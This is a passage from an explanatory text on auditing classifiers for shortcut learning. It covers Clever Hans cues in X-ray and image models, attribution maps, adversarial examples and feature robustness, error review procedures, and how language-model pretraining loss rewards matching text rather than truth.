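(The figure of 90% arises because the target rule's output changes only if the rule is right both before and after the edit, or wrong both times. If those errors are independent, that happens in 0.95² + 0.05² of cases.)

### Taking the cue away or showing it alone

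The best-known test that removes a cue involved a horse called Hans, who seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that he was responding to his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see their faces. Researchers now call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans" model. Geirhos and colleagues report a similar case in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by small differences in colour, although rats barely see colour. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell.

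Removing a cue from an image is harder. A black rectangle over the lettering may itself act as a cue, especially if the training images contained black borders. Software that fills the gap with plausible pixels may leave traces, and covering part of the lung would also remove evidence of the disease. A model that passes the test may also have switched to a second cue. To check for damage from the edit, an auditor can cover an irrelevant patch of the same size and see whether accuracy falls as much.

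Another method is to give every image the same cue, so that it no longer distinguishes the classes. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested a truck classifier built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They suspected that it recognised garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the photographs. When they inserted a logo into every image, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. A comparison model trained on labelled images was generally more stable in these tests, which makes it less likely that accuracy fell because the logo hid some useful part of the trucks.

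An auditor can also keep the cue and remove everything else. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a green hillside with no animals, which an image network may label as a herd of grazing sheep. This is good evidence that the background alone can produce the label, but it doesn't prove that the network ignores sheep when they are present. An almost empty image may also be so unlike the training data that the output means little. Image networks confidently label some abstract patterns as guitars.

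*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* applies the idea to whole datasets. It uses classifiers called shortcut detectives, each sensitive to a particular cue. If a detective can distinguish the positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones, its cue predicts the label. Sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Because the method tests the data, a particular classifier trained on COVIDx might still ignore both cues. A collection without these two cues could also contain others.

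Putting the cue into an otherwise ordinary image of another class is often more informative. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment with a patch that accompanies dogs in the training images. The researchers vary how often the patch appears in training and then insert it into test images of ships. A network that has learned the shortcut will label more of those ships as dogs. Because the researchers planted the cue, they also know what a method for finding shortcuts should find.

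### Edits that change only the target

In the clinic, the most direct test of the target rule is to change the signs of disease in an X-ray without changing the lettering. A radiologist could edit a healthy X-ray to show signs of the disease, and the auditor could check whether the output changed. D'Amour and colleagues call comparisons of matched versions of the same example contrastive evaluations. They can reveal a fault that would not be visible in an average over thousands of cases.

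Doing this by hand is slow, so it is tempting to let software search for the smallest edit that changes the output. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, show why this is risky. Let d measure how different two inputs are. The software looks for an edited input x′ that makes

d(x, x′) as small as possible, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The formula contains the model's output f but not the target g, so the edit may not change the disease. Researchers use the same computation to explain a classifier's decisions and to fool it with small, hidden changes to images.

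An edit that changes a classifier's output can explain the decision if the edited input means something to people. For example, a bank can tell an applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan, because both understand what income is. A single pixel has no such meaning, yet Browne and Swift cite work in which changing one pixel changed the class of most images. An auditor should therefore choose the edit and have a qualified person confirm that it changed only the intended feature before looking at the output.

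### COVID-19 classifiers at a new hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams reported that their models could detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year after the outbreak began that found a lack of clinically viable models, and it names shortcut learning as a major reason. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models to see what they had learned.

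They assembled two datasets. Dataset I resembled those the earlier teams had used. Its 112,120 negative images came from one American hospital and its 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, so any systematic difference between the two sources matched the label perfectly. Dataset II was meant to be fairer, with 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive images from the same region of Spain. But the negative images still came from a single hospital, while the positive ones came from several and were taken at a different time.

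The models trained on Dataset I did very well on held-back images from Dataset I but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. (Measured from chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5, halving a perfect score of 1 would leave 0.75.) Models trained on Dataset II also scored high internally and low on Dataset I, so drawing both classes from one region had not solved the problem. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of models to allow for random variation in training.

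A model's performance can also drop at a new hospital for reasons other than a shortcut. The disease might look different there, or the label might mean something else. Many of the positive images in Dataset I came from publications, which tend to show clear cases, whereas those in Dataset II came from patients who had tested positive and might have had normal lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted images in Dataset II as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The performance gap remained, even when they used simpler models, which some researchers had expected to be less prone to shortcuts.

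To find the cues, the team mapped which parts of the images influenced the model. The maps often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, as well as arrows, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. To test the letters, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of them raised the negative image's log odds by more than the letters had, and none lowered the positive image's by more.

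The team also trained a second kind of network to make negative images look positive, and vice versa. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also often added or removed letters and altered the borders. These edits helped reveal what distinguished the two sources. They would have been a poor test of whether the classifier used the lungs, because they changed the lungs along with the letters and borders.

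A shortcut can also work at a new hospital. The way the patient stood correlated with the diagnosis in both datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a classifier could use either one if it correlated with COVID-19 in both places. Since half of the performance had already disappeared and some of the rest could depend on such cues, DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the original performance came from real signs of the disease.

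This result also raises a problem for Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut as a rule that works on data like the training data but fails on data that differ. By that definition, a cue that works at every hospital tested so far would not yet count as a shortcut. An auditor is better off counting it, because a classifier that diagnoses COVID-19 from a patient's posture will fail as soon as a hospital changes how it positions patients.

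Testing at several new sites improves the chance of breaking such links, although a model may look better at one site than at another. D'Amour and colleagues tested ten copies of a classifier for eye disease that differed only in the random starting point of their final training. The copies' results varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, so one copy's good result with a new camera would be weak evidence that another copy would do well.

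### Scores for each subgroup

Splitting the existing results by subgroup takes less work than collecting images elsewhere. Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images, using sources much like those in Dataset I. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative cases, was 88.6%. When they split the test images by source, the classifier got every image from the American hospital right, but its balanced accuracy on the more varied images from the internet was only 75.2%. Among the internet images, it gave a false alarm for 40% of the people without COVID-19. The overall score was high partly because it included the hospital images, which were easy to classify and all came from people without the disease.

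Someone has to record the relevant groups before anyone can compare them. If the clinic had not recorded which machine took each image, it could not have found the 50 conflict cases. Grouping by an irrelevant feature can also hide the fault. The classifier might be equally accurate for men and women even if it fails for everyone whose image came from the "wrong" machine.

Small groups also produce large differences by chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions and found that their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. To see how much of this was noise, they shuffled the skin types among the images and recalculated the variation. Shuffling often produced as much variation as they had observed for skin type II (437 images, p = 0.29), but rarely for type IV (798 images, p = 0.03). They treat the type IV result as exploratory, which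 seems right given that they tested several groups.

### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

All of these tests work better when the auditor has some idea of the cue. Attribution maps can suggest one. They colour each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to the output, according to some method of sharing out the credit. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method passes the output back through the model, layer by layer, until every pixel p has a score Rₚ, and the scores add up to the output:

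Σ Rₚ = f(x)

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied LRP to two classifiers of everyday photographs. On horses, an older type of classifier had an average precision of 80.5% and a neural network had 81.6%. The LRP maps for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, while those for the older classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. Nobody had noticed the tags among the dataset's 9,963 images when setting up the benchmark.

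The maps only suggested that the tag mattered, so the researchers edited the images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer labelled it a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier labelled it a horse. It also recognised boats largely by the water beneath them and labelled a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

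Nobody can carefully check thousands of maps one by one. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person can inspect a few from each group. For the older classifier's horse images, SpRAy produced four groups. The classifier relied on a horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the copyright tag in the remaining two, one of upright photographs and one of wide photographs.

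SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network, which had passed the test with the tag. The network needed square images, so software filled the borders by repeating the pixels at the edge. In aeroplane photographs this usually made a plain blue strip, and the network had learned to use the strip to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye and missed the fault. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

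### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

A model can learn a shortcut even when it is trained without labels. Factories, for instance, often train a detector only on images of faultless products, then use it to flag any image that looks too different. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that every such detector it studied sometimes flagged the right image for the wrong reason, and that the wrong reasons differed between detectors.

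Kauffmann and colleagues examined a simple detector that scores each image by its distance from the nearest training images. Pixel maps showed that it relied mostly on the real defects and partly on the background. Further analysis traced most of the background's contribution to very fine detail. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths out such detail, the share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

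Kauffmann and colleagues also studied general-purpose image models, which other developers use as a starting point for their own classifiers. PubMedCLIP rated pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar partly because both images had text on them, and this probably contributed to the false alarms in the classifier built on it. Models trained by different methods relied on different cues in the same photographs, so the researchers blame the training methods more than the data. A hospital that buys a classifier built on such a model could therefore get a shortcut that training on the hospital's own data would not have produced.

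### How far to trust an attribution map

Attribution maps worked in the horse case, but a clear map can still mislead. The scores must add up to the output, but methods differ in how they divide it among the pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared LRP with gradient maps on networks that had learned a video game about breaking through a wall of bricks. Gradient maps show how much a small change to each pixel would affect the output. The trained networks broke through by digging a tunnel at the side. LRP showed the tunnel becoming important as training went on, while the gradient maps gave it no weight. The two methods measure different things, and an auditor who used only gradient maps would have missed the change in strategy.

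A map also shows where the influential pixels are, but not which of their properties matter. If a COVID-19 classifier relied on the sharpness of the whole image, a shortcut present in COVIDx, its map could still highlight the lungs and reassure a radiologist. DeGrave and colleagues preferred a method that is mathematically guaranteed to credit the pixels that affect the output. Such guarantees help establish that the model used a region, but not that it used the region as a doctor would. One quick check is to scramble the model's weights and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't reflect anything the model learned.

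Newer tools describe the cue in words or group the cases automatically, and their results are mixed. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading cues in sound recordings. The method clearly described the cue in three of the four cases where a classifier had learned a shortcut. In the fourth, it described a continuous sound when the planted cue was wind. It did not report a shortcut for any classifier that had not learned one. These results are encouraging, but planted cues may be easier to recognise than naturally occurring ones.

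Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy with little data and a cue that nearly always agreed with the class. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex and when very few cases broke the pattern. They also found that validation results were an unreliable way to choose between models when there were so few of these cases. The clinic has the same problem with its ten cases, and a better map does not solve it. If the lettering agrees with the diagnosis in nearly every image, the clinic will have to X-ray more patients on the machine whose lettering doesn't usually go with their diagnosis.

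## Sorting apparent errors by their cause

Tests for shortcuts show which cues a model uses, but they don't show what to do about a particular output that somebody calls wrong. Suppose the office with the spam filter has collected some of these apparent errors. In some cases the filter's output differed from the mark that staff had given the message, and in others an employee complained of finding mail in the wrong folder. The remedy depends on the cause. If the marks are wrong, for example, the office needs to correct them, and more training won't help.

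### Four questions, in order

The office needs adjudication, in which qualified people review individual cases and establish the target independently of the label. For unsolicited mail, these people are the recipient, who should know whether they asked for the message, and someone who can check the subscription records. They should reach their verdict before seeing the label or the filter's output, because people in doubt tended to side with the classifier in the experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, and a panel might do the same.

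The auditor then asks the following questions about each case and stops at the first "yes".

| Question | Cause, if the answer is yes | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Does the panel still disagree after seeing the full record? | Ambiguous case | The definition of the target, or the scoring, so that either answer counts |
| Does the output match the panel's verdict but not the label? | Faulty label | The label, since the filter was right |
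| Did a rule other than the target, stated in advance, predict this wrong output? | Success at a different task | The labels or data that rewarded the other rule |
| Does the output contradict both the label and the panel? | Plain mistake by both standards | The model, its inputs or the amount of training |

If staff marked a forged bank letter as genuine and the filter sent it to junk, the label is wrong. An offer from a supplier whom an employee met at a trade fair may be ambiguous, because it is unclear whether handing over a business card counts as asking for offers. A real invoice in the junk folder is probably a mistake by the filter. The newsletters are the most likely case of success at a different task, detecting bulk mail.

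Two kinds of case remain. An employee may complain about a newsletter that the records show she never requested. The filter, the label and the panel all agree in this case, and the complaint is mistaken. The filter may also repeat an isolated wrong mark. The label is at fault there too, but the output is still wrong for the user.

Anyone can find some description under which a wrong output counts as correct, which is the disjunction problem again. So an auditor who suspects that the classifier is following another rule should write that rule down and test it on conflict cases. For "bulk mail", these could be 50 newsletters that employees had requested and 50 unsolicited messages, each written to one person. If the filter junks nearly all the newsletters and delivers nearly all the personal messages, it is detecting bulk mail. If it junks only a few newsletters that resemble fraud, the description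 was wrong and those outputs are plain mistakes. Errors caused by a shortcut also pass this test. They may contradict the label as well as the target, but the remedy is to change the data that made the cue useful.

### Why reviewing only disagreements misleads

Software can easily list the messages where the filter and the label disagree, but the panel should also review some where they agree. Suppose the office tests the filter on 10,000 labeled messages and it disagrees with the label on 500, an error rate of 5% measured against the labels. The panel reviews 200 randomly chosen disagreements and 200 randomly chosen agreements.

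| | All messages | Reviewed | Filter wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter disagrees with label | 500 | 200 | 140 (70%) | 350 |
| Filter agrees with label | 9,500 | 200 | 12 (6%) | 570 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | | 920 |

The estimated error rate by the user's standard is 920 in 10,000, or 9.2%. If the panel had reviewed only disagreements, it would have found the filter right in 30% of them and cut the estimate from 5% to 3.5%. Such a review can only remove errors from the count, so it can't worsen a classifier's score. Here it would miss 570 of the 920 errors.

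The estimate is rough because it rests on samples. Its standard error is

√(0.95² × 0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.05² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.016

so the 95% margin is about 3 percentage points either way, and the true rate probably lies between 6% and 12%. Even the lower end is above the 5% that the labels gave. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the agreements, because each reviewed agreement stands for 47.5 messages and each reviewed disagreement for only 2.5. With the same 400 reviews, the office could have checked about 360 agreements and 40 disagreements, which would have narrowed the margin to about 2.4 points. But it would then have learned less about why the filter and the staff disagree.

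Ambiguous cases widen the range further. If the panel had been unable to settle another 4 of the 200 agreements, those 4 would represent 190 messages, and the estimate would range from 9.2% to 11.1% depending on how the office counted them. Reporting both figures is more honest than forcing the panel to vote.

A one-sided review also distorts comparisons. If the office corrects labels only where its current filter disagreed with them, then tests a competing filter on the corrected set, the current filter is no longer marked wrong for disagreeing with faulty labels. The competitor may have disagreed with other faulty labels, but nobody has reviewed those, so they still count as its errors. To compare the two fairly, the panel has to review disagreements from both filters, as well as messages where both filters agreed with the label.

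### What reviewers found in ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and for about a decade researchers ranked image classifiers by how often they reproduced its labels. The usual version has 1,000 classes and gives each photograph one label. A picture of a desk may show a keyboard, a screen and a mouse, so a model that correctly names one of them can be marked wrong because the label names another. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer et al., 2020) collected new labels for the test photographs using a more careful procedure that allowed several labels per picture. Recent models had improved much less when measured against the new labels than against the old ones, and some models predicted the new labels better than the original labels did.

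In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan and colleagues (2022) examined by hand every remaining mistake that a few of the best models made on a version of the test that already accepted more than one answer. The best models scored above 97% on this version. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were not mistakes. But about 40% were obviously wrong to the human reviewers, so blaming the labels for everything would have been equally misleading.

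This review started from outputs already counted as mistakes, so it was one-sided in the same way as the office's review. It showed that the test understated these models' accuracy on the cases examined, but it was not designed to find pictures where a model's output matched an incorrect label.

Expert review of this kind is slow. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev and colleagues (2023) wrote software to sort the errors by type and applied it to more than 900 models. The share of severe errors fell as ordinary accuracy rose. An accuracy score can therefore understate how good models are and still be useful for ranking them.

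### Pictures altered to change the output

The procedure is harder to apply to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a classifier give a chosen or wrong output. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a well-known case in which researchers added a faint pattern of pixels to a photograph of a panda. People could see no difference, but a network labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. In another case, a face recognition system identified a man as a particular actress 87% of the time when he wore glasses with a specially printed pattern.

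To make an altered photograph, software starts with an image x and a wrong class t, and looks for a new image x′ that makes

ℓ(f(x′), t) as small as possible, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ℓ is the loss and ε limits the size of the change. A panel would still see a panda, and the label would still be "panda", so the output looks like a plain mistake. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, dispute this. They argue that the added pattern can be one that really does go with the other class in ordinary photographs, even though people can't see it.

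They define a feature as any function φ that turns an image into a number. With two classes and labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·φ(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to every image. Suppose some faint texture scores 0.2 on average for planes and −0.2 for dogs, and an invisible change can move the score by 0.3 in either direction. The average of y·φ(x) is then 0.2 on ordinary images but −0.1 after the worst change, so the texture is useful but not robust. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish such a feature from the shape of a wing, because it rewards both only for predicting the label.

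To test whether networks use such features, the researchers trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled pictures. For each training picture, they picked another class, altered the picture very slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, every altered picture looked mislabelled, such as a dog marked "plane". They then trained a new network on only the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

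| Pictures used in training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. When the researchers chose the new class at random, the visible contents of a picture were almost no guide to its label, so the network must have learned mostly from something else. Using a fixed new class for each original class was a harder test. If every altered dog is labeled "horse", the shape of a dog predicts "horse" perfectly in training, and a network that learned shapes would label ordinary photographs of dogs "horse" and score close to zero. Yet the new network correctly classified 43.7% of ordinary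 CIFAR-10 photographs.

The experiment is good evidence that networks can classify ordinary photographs by patterns people don't notice. In a related test, the researchers built a training set containing mainly the features used by a network trained to resist small changes to its input. Networks trained on this set in the ordinary way were harder to fool. They were also less accurate on ordinary photographs, which is expected if the missing patterns had been useful.

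On this account, calling the altered panda a gibbon is a success at a different task, though the output is still wrong for anyone looking for pandas. The internal criterion rewarded the network for using any pattern that predicts the label, and the altered picture contains a pattern that predicts "gibbon".

### Alterations that teach nothing

The network used to alter the pictures had itself learned from correct labels, so the new network might only have been copying it. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a comment on the experiment, raises this objection and treats the result as a case of distillation, in which knowledge passes from one model to another through the new model's training examples. In their published reply, Ilyas and colleagues point out that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new one can't simply be reconstructing the old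 one's weights. The knowledge that passes between them must therefore be information in the pictures, which they say was their hypothesis.

Nakkiran (2019) posed a stronger challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* by constructing adversarial examples without useful patterns. He trained ten additional networks on the same problem as the target network, the one he wanted to fool. At each step, his software changed the picture to push the target network towards the wrong class while keeping the other ten at the right one. The resulting changes exploited quirks of the target network alone.

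Pictures altered by the standard method fooled the target network 99.6% of the time, and a freshly trained network gave the same wrong class 52.1% of the time. With Nakkiran's method, the figures were 98.6% and 0.8%. He then repeated the training experiment, labeling each altered picture with the class after the correct one in the list. The network trained on standard alterations classified 23.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. The network trained on his alterations classified 2.5% correctly but gave the next class in the list 75.9% of the time, because it had learned the visible shapes with the wrong names, as a person would have.

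Faulty labels can also make a network easy to fool. Nakkiran generated images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple rule could separate the two kinds even if an adversary changed every pixel by up to 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. But after a network was trained until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, an adversary could change its output for almost any test image with pixel changes of up to 0.01. The network had been robust early in training, before it fitted the faulty labels.

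Ilyas and colleagues accept these results and reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. If some do, removing every quirk from a model will still leave it open to attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also makes this distinction, reserving the name "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not directly use useful features.

An auditor can sort adversarial examples case by case. If one copy of a model misclassifies an altered picture but freshly trained copies classify it correctly, the output is simply a mistake by that copy. If most copies give the same wrong class, they probably rely on the same pattern, and the auditor can investigate where it comes from.

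A shared pattern does not necessarily belong to the photographs themselves. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built collections of pictures that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and trained networks on them in four ways. One method used labels, as in ordinary training. The other three used no labels, and trained networks to match different versions of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. The researchers then tested how well a simple classifier worked using what each network had learned, and expressed the result as a fraction of what the same method achieved with ordinary pictures.

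On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four fractions was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues had trained networks only with labels, and there the two kinds had looked about equally useful, at 0.854 and 0.823. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs when both were trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and not real features.

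The conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The non-robust features came from networks trained with labels, so other training methods were at a disadvantage from the start. A method's failure to use a pattern also doesn't prove that the pattern is absent. A system that sees only in black and white can't use the colour of a ripe tomato, for example, but the tomato is still red. The results do show that the patterns depend more on how people train networks than the phrase "features of the data" suggests.

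### Artefacts of the network

Buckner thinks the choice between noise and real features leaves something out. He compares it with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some future time t, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green, so past success alone cannot explain why we expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that had helped their ancestors survive. This explains why people favour the patterns they can see, but it does not show that patterns they can't see are useless for prediction. Some sciences might advance faster by using them.

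Buckner proposes that some of these patterns are artefacts. An artefact is a systematic pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world, like the flare that a bright light leaves in a photograph. The same lens will produce the flare again under the same light, but the flare isn't a property of the scene.

His other example is the Gibbs phenomenon, from mathematics. A signal that jumps from one level to another can be approximated by adding smooth waves, but near the jump the sum always overshoots the true level. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot is a reliable sign of where the jump is, so someone timing heartbeats from an electrical recording might find it useful. But it is misleading about the signal's height, so someone measuring the voltage to set a pacemaker could make a serious mistake.

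This fits adversarial examples well, because it allows a pattern to be both predictive and misleading. It also suggests why the dispute is hard to settle by experiment alone, since whether relying on an artefact is an error depends on what the user wants to know and whether the conditions that produced the artefact will continue. A company sorting its own holiday photographs may have no reason to give up accuracy by avoiding invisible patterns, but a car maker whose camera has to read road signs does, because anyone with a printer may be able to reproduce those patterns.

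A common way to look for artefacts is to study the same thing by several different methods and distrust whatever appears in only one. The experiment by Li and colleagues can serve as such a test. The non-robust patterns survived a change of network design but were of little use after a change of training method, as one would expect if many of them were artefacts of training with labels. Mathematicians can explain the overshoot, but nobody has yet explained how training produces these patterns, so their classification as artefacts remains provisional.

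### Changes that should have altered the output

A classifier can also fail by keeping its output the same when the right answer has changed. With g for the target, as before, the two failures are

oversensitivity: g(x′) = g(x), but f(x′) ≠ f(x)

excessive invariance: g(x′) ≠ g(x), but f(x′) = f(x)

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how much an image can change without changing a network's output. They built a network that loses no information about an image, so they could run it backwards. Some of the numbers it computes determine the output, and the rest have no effect on it. They combined the numbers that determine the output for one photograph with the remaining numbers from a second, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities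 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. They produced nearly the same effect in a standard network by adjusting an image gradually.

They trace the problem partly to log loss (cross-entropy), which rewards a network for predicting the label but gives no further reward for using everything in the picture that bears on the class. If fur alone predicts "dog" in the training data, the network can ignore the legs and ears. To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers, and penalise the main network whenever the second classifier succeeds.

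Making a model resistant to small changes can make this failure worse. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, a follow-up with handwritten digits, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) started with a digit such as an 8 and searched for the most similar example of another digit, such as a 3, after allowing for shifts and rotations. They then changed only the pixels needed to turn one into the other, on average about 26 of the 784. In a study with 40 people, participants saw 55% of the altered digits as a different digit, compared with 21% when the researchers instead limited how much each pixel could change.

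When people saw an altered digit as a different digit, an ordinary network agreed with them 54% of the time. A network designed to withstand changes to a few pixels agreed only 38% of the time, usually because it kept the original answer. The difference is about nine images, and another resistant model agreed 58% of the time, so resistance does not always reduce agreement. When the limit was on how much each pixel could change, the models gave only one correct answer between them on the successful alterations.

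Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether the right answer has changed. Jacobsen and colleagues made two altered versions of a photograph of a tennis ball. One looked nearly identical to the original, at a distance of 24.3. The other had the ball removed, leaving a strawberry as the main object, but its distance was only 23.2. A model that kept its output the same for every change up to 24.3 would therefore misclassify the strawberry image.

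Standard robustness tests usually keep the original label for the altered picture and count an unchanged output as correct. If the alteration has turned an 8 into a 3, the label is now wrong, and a model that still outputs 8 has made an error. Reviewing only the outputs that changed would miss this error, so someone also has to check a sample of altered pictures on which the output stayed the same.

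### Whether machines and people make the same mistakes

When people call a machine's error bizarre, they usually mean that a person wouldn't have made it. That is a separate matter from whether the output is wrong, and researchers can measure it. The simplest measure would be how often a person and a model are both right or both wrong about the same image, but two accurate classifiers will agree often by chance. Error consistency corrects for this. If o is the observed share of such agreement and e is the share expected by chance from their accuracies, it equals

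(o − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose a person and a model are each right about 90% of images. By chance, they would both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so the expected agreement, e, is 0.82. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of images, error consistency is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A value of 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images. Another measure, misclassification agreement, is how often they choose the same wrong class on images that both get wrong.

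Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, applied both measures to people and image classifiers using pictures distorted in many ways, such as by blurring or added noise. They ranked 65 conditions by how far each one reduced people's accuracy, relative to the normal spread of accuracy on undistorted pictures, whereas earlier comparisons had often grouped together distortions of very different difficulty. In 11 of the conditions, people did not do significantly better than guessing. The researchers left the most extreme conditions out of their comparison of models because an image that nobody can recognise, which an auditor would call ambiguous, provides little evidence of how anyone recognises things.

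No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently similar to people. Convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers (a newer design) when the distortion was mild, and less human-like ones when it was severe. Vision transformers were often more accurate on undistorted pictures, so higher accuracy did not bring more human-like errors. Only four people saw each condition, and Xu and colleagues note that the differences between model families may come from their training as well as their design.

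People can still predict some machine errors that they wouldn't make. Buckner describes experiments in which Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial images, many of them apparent nonsense, and asked which label a machine would give. For most of the images, people did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the networks capture what a picture looks like but have never learned to distinguish this from what it depicts. People make this distinction when they see that a cloud looks like a dog but don't take it for one.

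Human-like errors are not always desirable for the user. Suppose a nurse and a triage tool each misjudge 10% of patients. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 1% of patients, and when only one is wrong, the other could catch the mistake. With an error consistency of 0.5, both are wrong about 5.5%, and if they err on exactly the same patients, 10%. A tool whose mistakes look strange to the nurse may therefore be more useful to her, if she has the time and authority to overrule it.

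## Language models judged by a standard other than their training objective

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, spend most of their training as classifiers, in a stage developers call pretraining. The input is a stretch of text, and the classes are all the tokens (words or parts of words) that could come next. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the example of "The cat sat on the". The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, including "mat", "banana" and "aardvark", and training raises the probability of the one that actually came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the next token.

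The loss is log loss (cross-entropy). If c is the text so far, w is the token that followed and p̂ is the model's probability, the loss for that token is

−log p̂(w | c)

A language model's training loss depends on what the writer wrote, whether or not it was true. Suppose many training texts contain a sentence that begins "From the Moon, astronauts" and continues "can see the Great Wall of China" in 70% of them and "cannot see the Great Wall of China" in the other 30%. (The percentages are invented, but "cannot" is correct.) The table gives the average loss of two models, using natural logarithms.

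| | Probability of "can" | Probability of "cannot" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that matches the texts | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.61 |
| Model that favours the truth | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.64 |

A user who wants facts would be much better off with the second model, but further pretraining on these texts would make it more like the first.

### Whether a fluent falsehood is the model's own mistake

A model that continues the sentence with "can" has done well by the internal criterion of pretraining. Goldstein and Levinstein note that training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, only to find plausible or pleasing continuations. One could conclude that such a model never misrepresents the world, because its outputs are predictions about text.

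If a language model has no information about when someone was born, its best prediction gives each date a probability of 1/365. But chatbot software has to pick one date and print it, and that date will be wrong 364 times in 365. The falsehood appears only when someone treats the prediction as an answer, and the prediction itself was as good as it could be.

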